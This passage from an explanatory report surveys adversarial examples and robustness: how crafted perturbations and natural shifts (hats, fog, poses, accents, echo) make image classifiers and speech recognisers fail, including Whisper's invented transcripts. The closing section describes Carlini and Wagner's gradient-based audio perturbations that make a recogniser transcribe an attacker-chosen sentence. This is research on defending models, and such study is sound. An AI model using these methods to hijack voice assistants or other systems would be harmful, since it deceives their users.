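At 2/255, participants chose it 52% of the time. A neural network that hadn't been used to craft the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time, nearly 18 times as far from the 50% expected by chance. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), two of the researchers say that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. When people had to name what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at 16/255. The perturbations thus slightly bias a forced guess, but they don't make one object look like another.

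Earlier experiments with more obvious alterations gave mixed results. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a machine would give an altered picture. Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses from features such as colour, and found that agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of pictures and answers. The paired-picture experiment is less vulnerable to these problems because both copies show the same thing and the perturbations are faint.

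The weak effect on people fits the view that perturbations contain some real information about the wrong label. But the comparison with machines is uneven, because the researchers could follow a neural network's gradient and could only hope that the result would transfer to a brain. Nobody knows how to compute perturbations made for human vision, but Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that people with unlimited time might still be vulnerable to them.

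### Which explanations can be true together

Several of these accounts describe the same thing at different levels. Faint, useful patterns give a network a reason to rely on many small clues, superposition is one way of storing them, and near-linear arithmetic lets an attacker add up their effects. A shortage of data is also consistent with these accounts, since Ilyas and colleagues point out that a network that has to ignore fragile patterns can learn less from each picture and so needs more pictures.

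These explanations imply different remedies. If lack of data is the main cause, ordinary training on enough pictures of the same kind should produce a robust network, as in the example with 30 pictures. If useful but fragile patterns are the main cause, such training shouldn't be enough, because the pattern in the fur remains just as useful however many pictures the network sees. Veerabadran and colleagues cite evidence that robustness improves with larger training sets, but larger sets also tend to be more varied, so this evidence doesn't show which cause is the main one.

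Superposition predicts that a network with room to keep its features apart would be more robust even with the same training pictures, while the theory of fragile patterns predicts that it would still be vulnerable because nothing in its training would discourage it from using those patterns. Testing this requires a way to reduce superposition in a full-sized network without changing which patterns it learns.

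If perturbations worked only because of memorised labels and stray boundaries, a new network trained on them should learn nothing about normal pictures. That is true of Nakkiran's perturbations but not of the standard ones, so a single network can be vulnerable both because of these flaws and because it relies on patterns that carry real information about normal pictures.

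## Are natural failures and crafted failures the same weakness?

The explanations in the previous section concern crafted perturbations, but everyday photos are more likely to contain hats, fog and poor light. If both kinds of error came from the same weakness, training a network to resist crafted noise would also reduce its errors in bad weather, and a test for one kind of error could replace a test for the other. The evidence for a link is strong for random noise and weakens as natural changes become less like noise.

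### What errors in random noise imply

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that a network's error rate in random noise is reason to expect that tiny crafted perturbations will fool it. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "tabby cat" but mislabels 1% of copies with random noise added to every pixel value. The noise is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the decision boundary is flat, the error rate and the standard deviation determine its distance from the original photograph.

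Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, because a move parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it. That part also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, however many values the picture has. Since 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average, the boundary must be 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, away. The general formula is

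distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations (−2.33 for 1%).

The noise as a whole is much larger than 0.23, because its typical L2 size is σ times the square root of the number of pixel values:

| Values in the picture | Typical L2 size of the noise | Distance to the nearest error |
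|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| 150,528 (a usual ImageNet input) | 39 | 0.23 |

In the last row, the nearest error is about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. A perturbation of 0.23 spread evenly over the picture changes each value by 0.15/255, which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit picture can store.

Reducing the classifier's error rate in noise moves the boundary away very slowly. If it mislabelled one noisy copy in a million instead of one in a hundred, the distance to the boundary would only double, to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that even in very heavy noise, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away.

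### How well real networks fit

Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the formula might not apply to them. To check, Ford and colleagues took several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found the noise level at which each one mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies of a picture. They then used projected gradient descent to search for the error nearest to the clean picture. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. A network trained against crafted noise deviated the most, with errors further away than predicted.

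One example is a photograph of a panda. With noise of 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is 0.246 away, and a search aimed at the label found one at 0.189. But an untargeted search found a different error, "indri" (a lemur), at only 0.024. If the boundary were flat and that close, about 38% of the noisy copies would be labelled "indri", so either the network had very low confidence in its label for this picture or the boundary bends towards the picture.

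Another group found a similar gap between random and crafted noise. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, increased random noise until an ordinary ResNet-50 gave a wrong answer, which took a median L2 size of 39.0. Crafted noise limited to an L2 size of 0.12 cut the same network's accuracy from 75.2% to 41.1%.

For pictures that are already noisy, the link can be proved. The theorem about bell curves in the previous section applies to the noisy copies of a single photograph, because their noise follows a bell curve by construction, though it doesn't apply to photographs in general. At least half of the copies must lie within the formula's distance of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as the theorem allows, and the five networks that Ford and colleagues compared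 with this limit were already close to it. To keep crafted errors further away from noisy pictures, a network has to make fewer mistakes in noise.

For clean pictures, the link is only an observed pattern, and Ford and colleagues found an exception. A network trained against crafted noise on handwritten digits resisted small perturbations but was less accurate than an ordinary network in random noise (78.2% against 96.9% at a noise level of 0.3). It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which erases small changes but doesn't help when larger noise pushes pixels past the rounding point.

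### Different ways to reach the boundary

Even where the formula holds, a network can be practically immune to some levels of camera noise and still be easy to attack. Suppose the boundary is 0.23 away and a camera adds random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. To reach the boundary, the noise would have to be 7.4 standard deviations in that direction, which happens in fewer than one in a trillion pictures. An attacker who knows the direction needs a perturbation of only 0.23.

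Finding that direction requires the network's gradient, a surrogate network or many queries. Putting a hat on a cat requires none of these, and the owner who does it isn't trying to cause an error. A hat also doesn't act like random noise, because it covers the ears and may add evidence for the hat's own label. The error rate under random noise doesn't indicate how far such a change moves the logits. Ford and colleagues say that the relationship is more complicated for corruptions other than noise.

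### Does protection carry over?

If natural and crafted failures were the same weakness, training against crafted noise should also protect a network from natural changes. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the corruptions described earlier to CIFAR-10's small pictures. The table shows accuracy on some of the corruptions, averaged over five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Trained against crafted noise | Trained on random noise |
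|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (grain from poor light) | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions in the test | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

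Both kinds of training helped a great deal with grain and frosted glass but did serious harm in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the network trained against crafted noise scored 55.3%, while the ordinary one scored 85.7%. The improvement in the overall average hides these losses. Averages could hide similar losses in newer methods. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, a 2025 paper on a form of adversarial training, averages its results over 19 corruptions.

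The losses probably occur because fog and low contrast make real differences smaller. Suppose a tabby's stripes differ from the fur between them by 0.3, and low contrast reduces this to 0.03. That is about 8/255, the size of change that adversarial training often teaches a network to ignore, so the network may ignore the stripes too.

The results were worse on ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained against crafted noise was 29.1% accurate on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary version. The same kind of training lowered a ResNet-152's accuracy from 45.0% to 35.0%. The drop was again especially large for fog and contrast. But the ResNet-50 trained against crafted noise also lost about 15 points on clean pictures, so much of its loss on corrupted ones may reflect a general drop in accuracy.

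Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, explain part of the disagreement between studies. Earlier researchers had usually tested networks that were built to resist fairly large crafted perturbations. When Kireev and colleagues varied the epsilon used in training, a small value worked much better on CIFAR-10-C:

| Training of a ResNet-18 | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
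|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% |
| Against crafted noise of 1/255 | 82.7% |
| Against crafted noise of 8/255 | 73.8% |

A larger epsilon helps the network resist stronger attacks but lowers its accuracy on clean pictures, and at some point this loss outweighs the benefit on corrupted ones. So the network that best resists attacks is not the one that handles corruptions best. The gain on corrupted pictures also depends on the dataset. On 100 ImageNet classes, the best setting raised accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. On CIFAR-10, even well-tuned training made results worse for fog and contrast.

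Training on random noise also gives limited protection against crafted noise. Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on random noise and then attacked it with a very small L-infinity epsilon of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255. Its accuracy under attack was 28.1%, compared with 18.1% for the ordinary network and 58.5% for one trained against crafted noise. Random noise rarely points in the most damaging direction, so training on it exposes the network to few changes like those an attack makes.

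The share of noisy pictures in training also matters. Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained only on noisy pictures became tuned to that amount of noise and did worse on pictures with less. When half of the training pictures were clean, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. Their best training against crafted noise reached slightly less, 83.4%, so a network can become robust to corruptions without being trained on attacks.

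Resistance to crafted noise gives almost no protection against rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues searched for the worst combination of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shift of up to 3 pixels. An ordinary network then labelled 2.8% of the pictures correctly, and one trained against crafted noise labelled 6.0%. On handwritten digits, such training lowered accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. When the researchers combined crafted noise with the worst rotation and shift, the losses in accuracy roughly added up, as one would expect if the two attacks exploit different weaknesses.

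Taori and colleagues' comparison of 204 networks, described earlier, likewise found that resistance to crafted noise did not predict robustness to most natural shifts.

### Searching among natural changes

Some tests search for errors as an attacker would, but only among changes that could also occur naturally. The grid search over rotations and shifts described earlier is an example.

Even a very short search causes much of the loss in accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random combinations per ImageNet picture and kept the worst, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 47.8%, compared with 63.4% after a single random one. This search requires no knowledge of the network's weights, and an owner who takes ten casual snapshots of a cat performs much the same search by accident. The results also show that some pictures are far more fragile than others. If the failures were spread evenly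 over the pictures, the network would have classified only about 1% (0.634¹⁰) of them correctly on all ten tries, rather than 47.8%.

The network may misclassify a picture at a slight tilt but classify it correctly at a steeper one. Because the misleading angles don't form one continuous range, following the gradient is a poor way to find them. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that grid search works best for finding the worst cases. In some of its experiments, a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly more than a coarser one did, so a coarse grid seems to come close to the true worst case.

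Training on random rotations and shifts may help a network with typical ones but not with the worst ones. When Engstrom and colleagues added them to a network's ImageNet training, its accuracy on randomly changed pictures rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, but its worst-case accuracy under the grid search rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. The method worked much better on CIFAR-10, where worst-case accuracy rose from 2.8% to 58.9%.

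Turning the object itself is a bigger change than turning the photograph, because it brings other sides into view. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) placed 3D models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, in random poses on a plain background. The ImageNet classifier Inception v3 labelled 83% of the usual views correctly, but over all rotations, positions and distances, its median accuracy across the objects was only 3.09%.

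Many of these poses show distant or upside-down vehicles, so the 3.09% is not an error rate for street photographs. The finding that a turn of only 8 to 10 degrees could be enough to change a correct answer is more relevant to everyday use. The researchers also found real photographs online in which the classifier mislabelled objects in odd poses, and reproduced those poses with their models.

Alcorn and colleagues report that 99.9% of the poses that misled Inception v3 also misled AlexNet, and 99.4% misled ResNet-50. This is much weaker evidence of a shared flaw than the transfer of crafted noise between networks, because if the other networks also fail on about 97% of all poses, they would get nearly all of these wrong anyway. The 75.5% figure for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different pictures, is harder to judge without its error rate on random poses.

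The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places this study on the border between adversarial robustness and generalisation to unfamiliar inputs. The search picks poses because they cause errors, but it doesn't have to keep the change small. Alcorn and colleagues attribute the failures to the poses being unfamiliar, since ImageNet contains few overturned buses.

### Failures among familiar pictures

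If unfamiliarity fully explained these failures, a network should have none within the range of pictures it was trained on. Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*, using computer-generated pictures whose range they could specify exactly.

An earlier version of the work, *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), describes how the pictures were made. The researchers took 40 3D models from each of 11 categories and rendered about 1,000 pictures of each. They gave all the models the same plain surface and background, so that no background could act as a misleading clue. They drew the camera and lighting settings at random from fixed ranges, so that no view was systematically rarer than another, and used the same ranges for the test pictures.

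Starting from a correctly labelled picture, their program tried a batch of nearby camera settings, moved towards the ones most likely to cause an error and tried again, without leaving the training range. For a ResNet-18, it found a failure near 71% of the pictures, after moving the camera by an average of 1.83% of its range. When it changed the lighting instead, it found failures near 42%, with an average change of 6.52%. Results for other networks varied widely:

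| Network | Accuracy on random test pictures | Failure found by moving the camera | Failure found by changing the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| Network with blurring before subsampling | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Network designed to ignore shifts | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 58% | 85% | 65% |

The networks that made more errors on random pictures also tended to have more failures close to pictures they got right. This fits Ford and colleagues' argument that ordinary errors imply nearby ones, although the table covers few networks and they differ in other ways. The errors were spread over the whole range of camera positions. People have more trouble with upside-down objects and unusual viewpoints, but the networks showed no clear pattern of this kind.

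These results rule out the claim that natural errors come only from inputs outside the training distribution, but the errors may still come from pictures that are unlike the particular examples the network has seen. Ten numbers describe the camera in these scenes, and each light adds another 11. Splitting the range of each camera number in half gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, about as many as there are training pictures of each object. A test picture can therefore lie well within the training range and still have no close neighbour among the training pictures. That explanation would fit Azulay and Weiss's finding that one-pixel shifts cause more errors on pictures that are less like their nearest training examples.

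Madan and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which inputs with many dimensions lie close to the true boundary between categories, where there are too few training examples to show exactly where the boundary is. In simple artificial data, the failures clustered near the true boundary. With 100 input values per example, the search still found a failure near every correct answer after 20,000 found failures were added to 100,000 training examples. For the rendered objects, the researchers couldn't check where the true boundary was. The explanation is less convincing there, because moving a camera by 2% doesn't make a car look almost like a different kind of object to a person.

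They also found failures in both a ResNet-18 and CLIP by generating slightly different views of real ImageNet photographs. But nobody knows the exact range of ImageNet's photographs, so these new views are only approximately within it.

Adding cats in hats to the training pictures would remove one cause of errors, but the network would probably still get some pictures wrong because of their angle or lighting.

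### Choosing between an average and a worst case

The average error rate is the right measure when inputs are not chosen based on how the model handles them, provided that the test set contains each kind of picture about as often as it appears in use. Suppose 95% of an owner's photographs show a bare-headed cat, with an error rate of 2%, and 5% show it in costume, with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate, which is what matters for sorting an album, is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. A worst-case search over every possible hat would make the program look almost useless, though the owner may never photograph the cat in the hats that cause errors.

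A worst case is the right measure when someone can choose the input and benefits from an error. The test must then allow whatever that person could really do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that studies of defences had mostly considered "abstract, toy games" in which the attacker may make only tiny changes. They define an adversarial example more broadly than this report does, as any input designed to cause an error, and distinguish five limits on what an attacker may submit. The table applies these limits to an imaginary website that bans cat photographs.

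| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given picture with changes nobody can detect | A tabby photograph that must look identical to the original |
| A given picture whose content stays the same | The same tabby, cropped, tinted or with a hat drawn on |
| Any picture with the required content | Any cat, in any pose or costume |
| Any picture that looks genuine | Any believable photograph |
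| Any input at all | Coloured static |

Someone who wants to share cat pictures on this site has no reason to make the changes invisible, because the other cat lovers don't mind a crop or a hat. Gilmer and colleagues give the real example of people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches. The streamers crop the video or film a television screen to get past automatic copyright checks, and viewers put up with the result. A test with an epsilon of 8/255 would miss all of these changes.

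It also matters what attackers know and whether they choose their method before or after the defender trains the model. An attacker who can see the weights can follow the gradient, while one who can only submit pictures may be limited to a few tries. If attackers must choose a method before training, the defender can train the model on examples of it. If they can adapt afterwards, the model has to withstand every method available to them.

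Rare failures can matter even without an attacker if a system has enough chances to fail. A cat-flap camera that takes 30 pictures per second takes 108,000 per hour, so an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce about one error per hour on average. If a single wrong answer locks the cat out, the designer needs to know which ordinary angles and lighting cause errors and how often those conditions occur. Searches like those by Engstrom et al. and Madan et al. can find such conditions, and a sample of real footage can show how common they are.

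## Does the same happen with sound?

Speech recognisers fail in the same two ways as image classifiers. They get words wrong when a room echoes or an accent is unfamiliar, and an attacker can add faint noise that makes them write a sentence the attacker has chosen. But a recogniser produces a sequence of words, so one error can lead to others, and it may write whole sentences that nobody spoke. It is also harder to say when a change to a recording is small, because whether people can hear the change depends on the other sounds around it.

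### From a waveform to words

A digital sound recording is a list of air pressure measurements, commonly 16,000 per second for speech. At that rate, 30 seconds of sound is 480,000 numbers, about three times as many as in a typical ImageNet input. Many recognisers first turn this list, called the waveform, into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each range of pitch is at each moment.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper turns sound into a grid of numbers. Every 10 milliseconds, Whisper starts a new 25-millisecond window and measures the strength of 80 frequency bands in it. Thirty seconds of sound become a grid of 3,000 columns and 80 rows, which a network can process much like a picture.

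A program that only names sounds can work like an image classifier, with one logit for each label on a list, such as "meow" or "siren". A speech recogniser can't have a label for every possible sentence, so DeepSpeech, an older recogniser, gives a probability to each letter, the space and a blank symbol 50 times per second. A fixed rule merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so k, i, i, t, blank, t, e, n becomes "kitten".

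Whisper generates its transcript one token at a time, using both the sound and the text so far. It is therefore partly a language model, and can often infer an unclear word from context.

Context can also mislead a speech recogniser. Suppose it has written "the cat wore a" and must choose between "fez" and "hat". The sound gives "fez" a score of 5 and "hat" a score of 1, while the context adds 3 to "hat" because it is the more common word. "Fez" wins by 5 to 4. If noise halves the scores from the sound, "hat" wins by 3.5 to 2.5. These numbers are invented, and a real network doesn't keep the two kinds of evidence separate. The sentence still reads fluently, so nothing in it shows that a word is wrong. This is consistent with *REMORA* (2026), a study of a voice-operated memory aid, which found that noise causes errors almost entirely by replacing words, not by dropping or adding them.

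### Wrong words and decibels

The usual measure of a transcript is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words spoken

Suppose someone says "my cat wore a red hat" and the transcript reads "my cat saw a hat today". "Saw" replaces "wore", "red" is missing and "today" is extra. Three errors in six spoken words give an error rate of 50%. The rate can exceed 100% because the transcript can contain any number of extra words. If someone says "no" and the transcript reads "thank you very much", there are four errors for one spoken word, so the rate is 400%.

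The formula gives every word equal weight. *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) tested speech recognisers for the British bank NatWest with 2,919 spoken questions about money. A language model read each transcript and turned it into a database query. Some transcripts had "sixteen" or "six" instead of "60", so a customer who asked about 60 days of spending would get a confident answer about 16 or 6 days.

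Recognisers with lower word error rates generally led to more correct queries, but there were exceptions. With another voice in the background, one recogniser had an error rate of 49.8%, yet 67% of the queries were right. Most of its errors were added filler words, and it kept the important words.

To say how loud the noise in a recording is, researchers use the signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio in decibels (dB) = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise)

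The ratio of a voice to a cat's purr is 20 dB if the voice has 100 times the power, 10 dB if it has ten times the power, and 0 dB if the two are equally strong. Power grows with the square of a sound wave's height, so at 20 dB the voice's wave is ten times as high as the purr's.

### Noise, echoes and telephones

In 2022, Radford and colleagues added white noise or pub chatter to clear audiobook recordings. They compared the speech recogniser Whisper with 14 others trained at least partly on such audiobooks. With very little noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB), many of the others were more accurate than Whisper. When pub noise was loud enough to bring the ratio below 10 dB, all of them were less accurate than Whisper.

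Whisper also did better on other kinds of recording. On clear audiobooks, one version of Whisper and one version of Wav2Vec 2.0, a recogniser trained on audiobooks, both had an error rate of 2.7%. On 13 other test sets, including phone calls, meetings and dinner parties, Whisper's error rate averaged 12.8% and Wav2Vec's 29.3%. Whisper therefore has high effective robustness, in the sense used earlier for images. Like CLIP, it was trained on a huge and varied dataset, 680,000 hours of sound from the web, so some of the test recordings may resemble its training data.

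Adding more training data reduced errors by less and less. When Radford and colleagues trained one Whisper design on different amounts of data, its average English error rate fell from 30.5% with about 3,400 hours of audio to 10.9% with 54,000 hours, but only to 9.9% with the full 680,000.

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader test, with 114 kinds of difficulty, including noise, echo, accents, changes of speed and crafted noise. Its scores for natural conditions divide the rise in word error rate by an estimate of how much the sound quality fell. These scores, where lower is better, are useful for comparing recognisers, but they are not percentage points.

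| Recogniser | Error rate on clear speech | Score: background noise | Score: echo and room acoustics | Score: accents | Score: distant microphone at gatherings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 3.1 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 40.9 |
| Canary-1B | 6.0% | 4.4 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 45.7 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 19.0 | 37.3 | 60.6 | 77.3 |

Canary-1B led a well-known public ranking of speech recognisers at the time, but it was much more sensitive than Whisper to echo and to changes in speed and pitch. All three recognisers had difficulty with speech recorded by a distant microphone in a room full of people.

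The best recent speech recognisers cope well with noise or echo alone. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers on short recordings made on mobile devices. The error rate of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which passes the sound to a pretrained language model, rose from 4.7% to 7.4% with noise as strong as the speech, and to only 5.0% in a simulated room where sound took a second to die away. Whisper large-v3's error rate rose from 7.8% to 12.1% with the noise and to 8.4% with the echo. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) also reports that noise at 10 dB had little effect on the overall error rate.

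In *REMORA*, however, even mild echo did as much damage as substantial noise. Echo also harms some audio-language models, which take in sound and text and answer in text, more than others. In *VCB Bench* (2025), it cut the score of Step-Audio 2 mini from 76 to 38.

Combining several problems raises the error rate further. In the NatWest test, the average error rate was 6.0% for clean recordings, 9.8% with echo, 11.8% with noise, 12.9% over a simulated telephone line and 20.0% with other people talking. It reached 28.6% when the researchers combined the effects of a poor device, sound compression and a quieter speaker.

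The style of speech also matters. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied the same changes to sentences read aloud and to spontaneous conversations. The table gives the average error rates of seven recognisers for English.

| Change | Read sentences | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Landline compression (G.711) | 10.4% | 20.5% |
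| Mobile phone compression (GSM) | 5.2% | 22.9% |
| Distortion from too loud a signal | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Short bursts of noise between words | 6.7% | 87.6% |

The result in the last row is surprising because the noise covers none of the speech. The researchers inserted three or five bursts of 0.2 or 0.4 seconds between fragments of speech, adding at most two seconds. In Japanese and Korean conversation, the same change raised the character error rate, which counts characters instead of words, to about 140%. The rate can exceed 100% only if the recognisers add text that wasn't spoken. A few recordings with very long additions, or one especially weak recogniser, could account for much of this average.

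### Accent, dialect and speed

An unfamiliar accent is a natural distribution shift, like a cat in a hat. Many people can easily understand the speaker, but the training recordings contain few similar voices.

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial speech recognisers made roughly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers, according to Ginjala and colleagues. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* cites a similar result from home healthcare, where an Amazon service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients.

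The gap remains in newer recognisers. All nine that Ginjala and colleagues tested had their highest error rate for Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for White speakers. Whisper large-v3 had a much smaller gap, 10.3% against 9.4%, but made more errors for both groups. All speakers read sentences from the same set, so differences in vocabulary can't explain these gaps.

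A larger model can also do worse on one accent. On recordings of people with Indian accents, the error rate was 13.2% for Whisper medium and 19.0% for the larger Whisper large-v3. The larger model replaced fewer words but added many more, partly because it sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase. One repeated phrase can add dozens of words, so a few of the 511 recordings may have caused much of the increase.

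The way a program feeds sound to a recogniser can affect its accuracy as much as the speaker's accent does. In the NatWest test, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 11.4% for Scottish speakers when it processed whole recordings and 22.2% when it received them in one-second pieces. For the other three groups of speakers, the same change added 1 to 3 percentage points. Most of the other recognisers did at least as well with Scottish speakers as with those from southern England.

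Speeding up a recording can also cause more errors. When the recordings in *PAREDA* (2026), a collection of discussions between researchers, were sped up by half, the error rate of OpenAI's hosted Whisper service rose from about 18% to 26% for Australian speakers and from 10% to 15% for Indian speakers.

### Words that nobody spoke

Unlike an image classifier, which has to pick a label, a speech recogniser can leave the transcript empty. Whisper was trained to output a "no speech" marker for stretches of audio without speech, but it often writes text for them anyway.

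*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a study in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), every OpenAI version tested produced text for all 4,421 speechless clips, while a version adapted for Malaysian speech did so for only 8.5% of them. The studies used different recordings, and perhaps different settings, so these figures are not general rates.

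The recogniser's internal values do seem to indicate when nobody is speaking, but this doesn't reliably stop it from writing text. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that a simple linear classifier could use Whisper's internal values to separate speech from other sounds, even though Whisper wrote confident text for both.

Recognisers also invent text when someone is speaking. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven recognisers on 57,390 short segments of company earnings calls, then selected 3,611, mainly those on which the recognisers disagreed most. Professional annotators listened to these and marked any text in the transcripts that didn't correspond to the sound. Depending on the recogniser, 21% to 44% of the transcripts contained such text.

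Those percentages are high because the researchers chose difficult segments. Whisper large-v3 invented or wrongly repeated text in 858 of them, so it made such errors in at least about 1.5% of all 57,390 segments in the collection. This is close to an earlier estimate, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contain unsupported text.

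Much of the invented text is short and polite. On average, a recogniser's ten most frequent inventions made up 55% of its total, and "you", "thank you" and "okay" were among the most common. However, a language model judge rated more than a quarter of each recogniser's inventions as severe, meaning they contradicted or changed what the speaker meant.

Audio-language models can do the same. *MECAT* (2025) shows several models' descriptions of two clips without speech. For one clip, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B reported someone saying "I'm going to go ahead and do that", whereas Gemini 3 Pro correctly reported no speech. But in an example from *Mega-ASR* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro wrote a fluent but unrelated sentence for a distant voice, while Qwen3-ASR wrote nothing. The developers of a competing recogniser chose that example, so it shows only that the error can happen.

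### How one error leads to others

In a transcript, as in the long written answers described earlier, an early token can change everything that follows, and this can produce a loop. If Whisper has written "the 1st day of the 1st day of", that text makes it more likely to write the same words again. Ginjala and colleagues silenced parts of recordings to test how recognisers handle missing sound. Whisper added 51,797 words, 86% of them in such loops. Recognisers built on a pretrained language model added far fewer, so a strong language model doesn't by itself cause the problem.

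Errors can also pass from one stretch of sound to the next. Whisper processes at most 30 seconds at a time and uses its predicted word times to decide where the next stretch begins. A wrong time can make it skip words or transcribe them twice. Whisper can also receive the previous stretch's transcript as context. Radford and colleagues found that providing this context lowered the error rate from 19.4% to 18.1% on interviews with African American speakers but raised it from 4.6% to 6.2% on clips from a comedy show.

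DeepSpeech and Wav2Vec don't feed their output text back into the network, so this kind of loop can't occur. But they have less context to use when the sound is unclear.

### A delay of less than a millisecond

Moving a recording slightly in time is like shifting a picture by one pixel, and it can greatly change the raw numbers. For example, a steady tone of 1,000 vibrations per second, measured 16,000 times per second, repeats every 16 measurements. If it starts eight measurements (half a millisecond) later, every peak falls where there was a trough, and every value changes sign. The difference between the two recordings is twice as large as the tone itself, but they sound the same.

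Whisper's spectrogram removes most of this difference because it records how strong each frequency is, not where the peaks of its wave fall. Some sensitivity to position remains because the windows start every 160 measurements and a later layer keeps only every second position. A delayed sound therefore lines up exactly with the original grid only if the delay is a multiple of 320 measurements, or 20 milliseconds. For other delays, the overlap between windows smooths the changes, much as blurring does in an image network, so a tiny delay should seldom change a word in the middle of a recording.

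Losing a little sound is more likely to matter at the end of a recording, where it can cut off part of a word. Tay and colleagues point out that a speech recogniser may then complete the phrase with likely words that nobody said. This would be dangerous if a voice assistant turned "delete" into "delete all".

### A sentence chosen by the attacker

Crafted noise can change a whole sentence in a speech recogniser's transcript, not just one word. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered recordings so that DeepSpeech transcribed them as any sentence they chose. For example, "My cat wore a red hat" could be transcribed as "order more cat food", while a listener would still hear the original sentence.

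They measured the perturbation δ against the original recording x by comparing the highest peaks:

relative loudness = 20 × log₁₀(highest peak of δ / highest peak of x)

A negative number means the perturbation is quieter. The researchers used the network's gradient to search for a perturbation that gave the chosen sentence a high probability. Each time they found one, they lowered the loudness limit and searched again, until the search failed.

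They tried to get each of 100 recordings transcribed as ten different wrong sentences. All 1,000 attempts succeeded, with every letter of the transcription matching the chosen sentence. The perturbation's average loudness was −31 dB relative to the recording, which means its highest peak was about 1/35 of the recording's. This is coincidentally close to the usual limit for images, 8/255, which is about 1/32 of the pixel range.

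| Original sound | Result | Average loudness of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Chosen sentence | −31 dB |
| Speech, with the simplest way of reading out the letters | Chosen sentence | −38 dB |
| Classical music | Chosen sentence | −20 dB |
| Speech | No text | below −45 dB |

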